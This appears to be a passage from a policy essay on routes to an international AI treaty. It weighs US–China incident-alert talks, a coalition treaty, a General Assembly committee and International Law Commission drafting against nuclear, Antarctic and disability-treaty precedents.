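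On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. A week later, their public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

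Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi called for coordination on safety, while Trump opposed global rules. Bessent said the next day that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. The scope is unclear from his account. In the interview quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first said "any military decisions" and then "major military actions", which would be a much narrower promise. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military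 AI*.

The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, but it is unclear whether it took place. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in Miami in mid-December. Meanwhile, the rivalry has intensified. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres.

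The dialogue has produced nothing binding so far. The incident channel is the part that could become binding soonest. In September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. The agreement was a few pages long and bound both countries from the day they signed it, without a vote in the US Senate. An AI version would have to define a serious incident and set a deadline for reporting it. It would not limit what either country could build, so even the current US government might accept it.

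The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows how two rivals can turn a private bargain into a wider treaty. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts to the disarmament conference in Geneva, leaving the article on inspections blank because they had not agreed on it. The treaty opened for signature in July 1968 and entered into force in March 1970. Countries without nuclear weapons won promises of access to peaceful nuclear technology and of talks on disarmament. Nearly every state has since joined, although France and China waited until 1992, and India, Israel and Pakistan have never joined.

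Other governments would ask for similar promises on AI, and many would resent rules written by the two countries with the most to gain from them. But the limits would apply from the start to the companies that build most of the strongest models. The obstacle is that the US government does not currently want such limits.

### A treaty among willing states

A smaller group of states would not have to wait for the United States or China. The Antarctic Treaty shows how quickly such a group can work. After more than a year of preparatory meetings, the 12 states then active in Antarctica finished the text at a conference that lasted about six weeks in late 1959. Other countries may join, but they get a vote only if they do substantial research there. The voting members may inspect one another's stations at any time.

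An AI treaty could likewise give votes to states that host large data centres or contribute staff to joint testing. But the comparison fails on membership, because the 12 included both superpowers. A group such as the EU, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan and South Korea would include some important chip suppliers and very large markets, but few developers of the most capable models.

Such a group could still be useful. If Australia had belonged to it, OpenAI might have had to report the Medicare breach promptly as a condition of selling its products in any member country. Members could also test models together and share the results. Strict limits on training would achieve less, since most training takes place outside the member countries. Rival blocs might also form. China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and merging two groups with different rules might be harder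 than creating them.

### A committee of the General Assembly

The General Assembly could instead give the whole job to an ad hoc committee, as it did for cybercrime. The convention on the rights of persons with disabilities is a better model for involving experts. The Assembly set up a committee in December 2001 to consider proposals for that convention. In January 2004 a working group of 27 governments, 12 non-governmental organisations and one national human rights institution wrote a draft in two weeks. The Assembly adopted the convention in December 2006, and it entered into force in May 2008.

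The committee took five years without unusual luck, while the Commission's route would take that long even in the best case. An AI committee could also put engineers and safety researchers in a working group from the start to catch technical loopholes that lawyers might miss.

The committee would have no more power than the Commission to make the United States ratify a treaty. The United States signed the disability convention in 2009, but the Senate's 61 to 38 vote in December 2012 fell five votes short of the two thirds needed for ratification. More than 190 parties have joined the convention. A disability treaty can work well without the United States because each country mostly changes its own laws, but an AI treaty that left out American laboratories would lose much of its purpose.

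### Dividing the work

The Assembly could also split the subject between the Commission and a committee of states. The Commission would draft the general duties to prevent harm, notify other states and compensate victims. The committee, advised by a technical body, would negotiate the inspections and the limits on training. The Commission's articles could then become the main treaty, with the limits set out in annexes. Both groups would need the same definition of advanced AI, so the Assembly would first have to decide which of them writes it.

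Legal quality is one reason to involve the Commission. Its members know how courts have applied duties of prevention and liability, and they are less likely than negotiators working late at night to leave gaps between articles. The advantage is modest, because governments have their own lawyers and the disability committee drafted its convention without the Commission.

A treaty drafted through the UN would have a stronger claim to universality than the Council of Europe's convention, which no African state has signed and only one Latin American state, Uruguay, has. The International Law Commission's members come from every region, and all UN member states can comment on its drafts. Governments that distrust a text written in Washington or Strasbourg might find the Commission's easier to accept, though they would still want something in return for joining.

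A Commission project might also outlast the politicians who oppose it. The US–China dialogue depends heavily on two leaders who get on well, and Trump has about two years left in office, as The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* points out. Under the model referral, the first draft would be due in 2029, after his successor takes office. Commission members could continue their work under a new president because they take no instructions from governments. The next president may not like the draft any better, though, and even a more supportive president would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

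Delay is the main argument against dividing the work, and it applies most clearly to notification. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union took two days to announce the accident. Government experts met at the IAEA that summer, and on 26 September states adopted a convention requiring early notification of nuclear accidents. It entered into force a month later because it needed the consent of only three states. The experts moved quickly partly because the agency had published guidelines on the subject the year before. An AI incident treaty could follow the same course, so it would make little sense to wait for the Commission to finish the article on notification in 2031.

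The division could also leave too few people for each part of the work. Many small countries have only a few diplomats who can follow both law and AI, and those diplomats already have to attend the Global Dialogue and the autonomous weapons talks. Sending comments to the Commission in Geneva while negotiating limits in New York would favour governments with large legal departments. Campaigners have the same problem, because lobbying for a referral would leave them less time to work on national laws or the US–China talks.

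Governments could use each part of the work as an excuse to delay the other. A government could refuse to discuss limits until the Commission has defined the general duties, then tell the Commission to avoid anything under negotiation, as governments did in its work on the atmosphere. The Assembly could reduce this risk by stating in the referral that neither group need wait for the other and that states remain free to conclude agreements in the meantime. Leaving notification out of the referral and giving it to a short conference would be safer still. The Commission would then handle only prevention and liability, where taking longer to draft carefully would do less harm.
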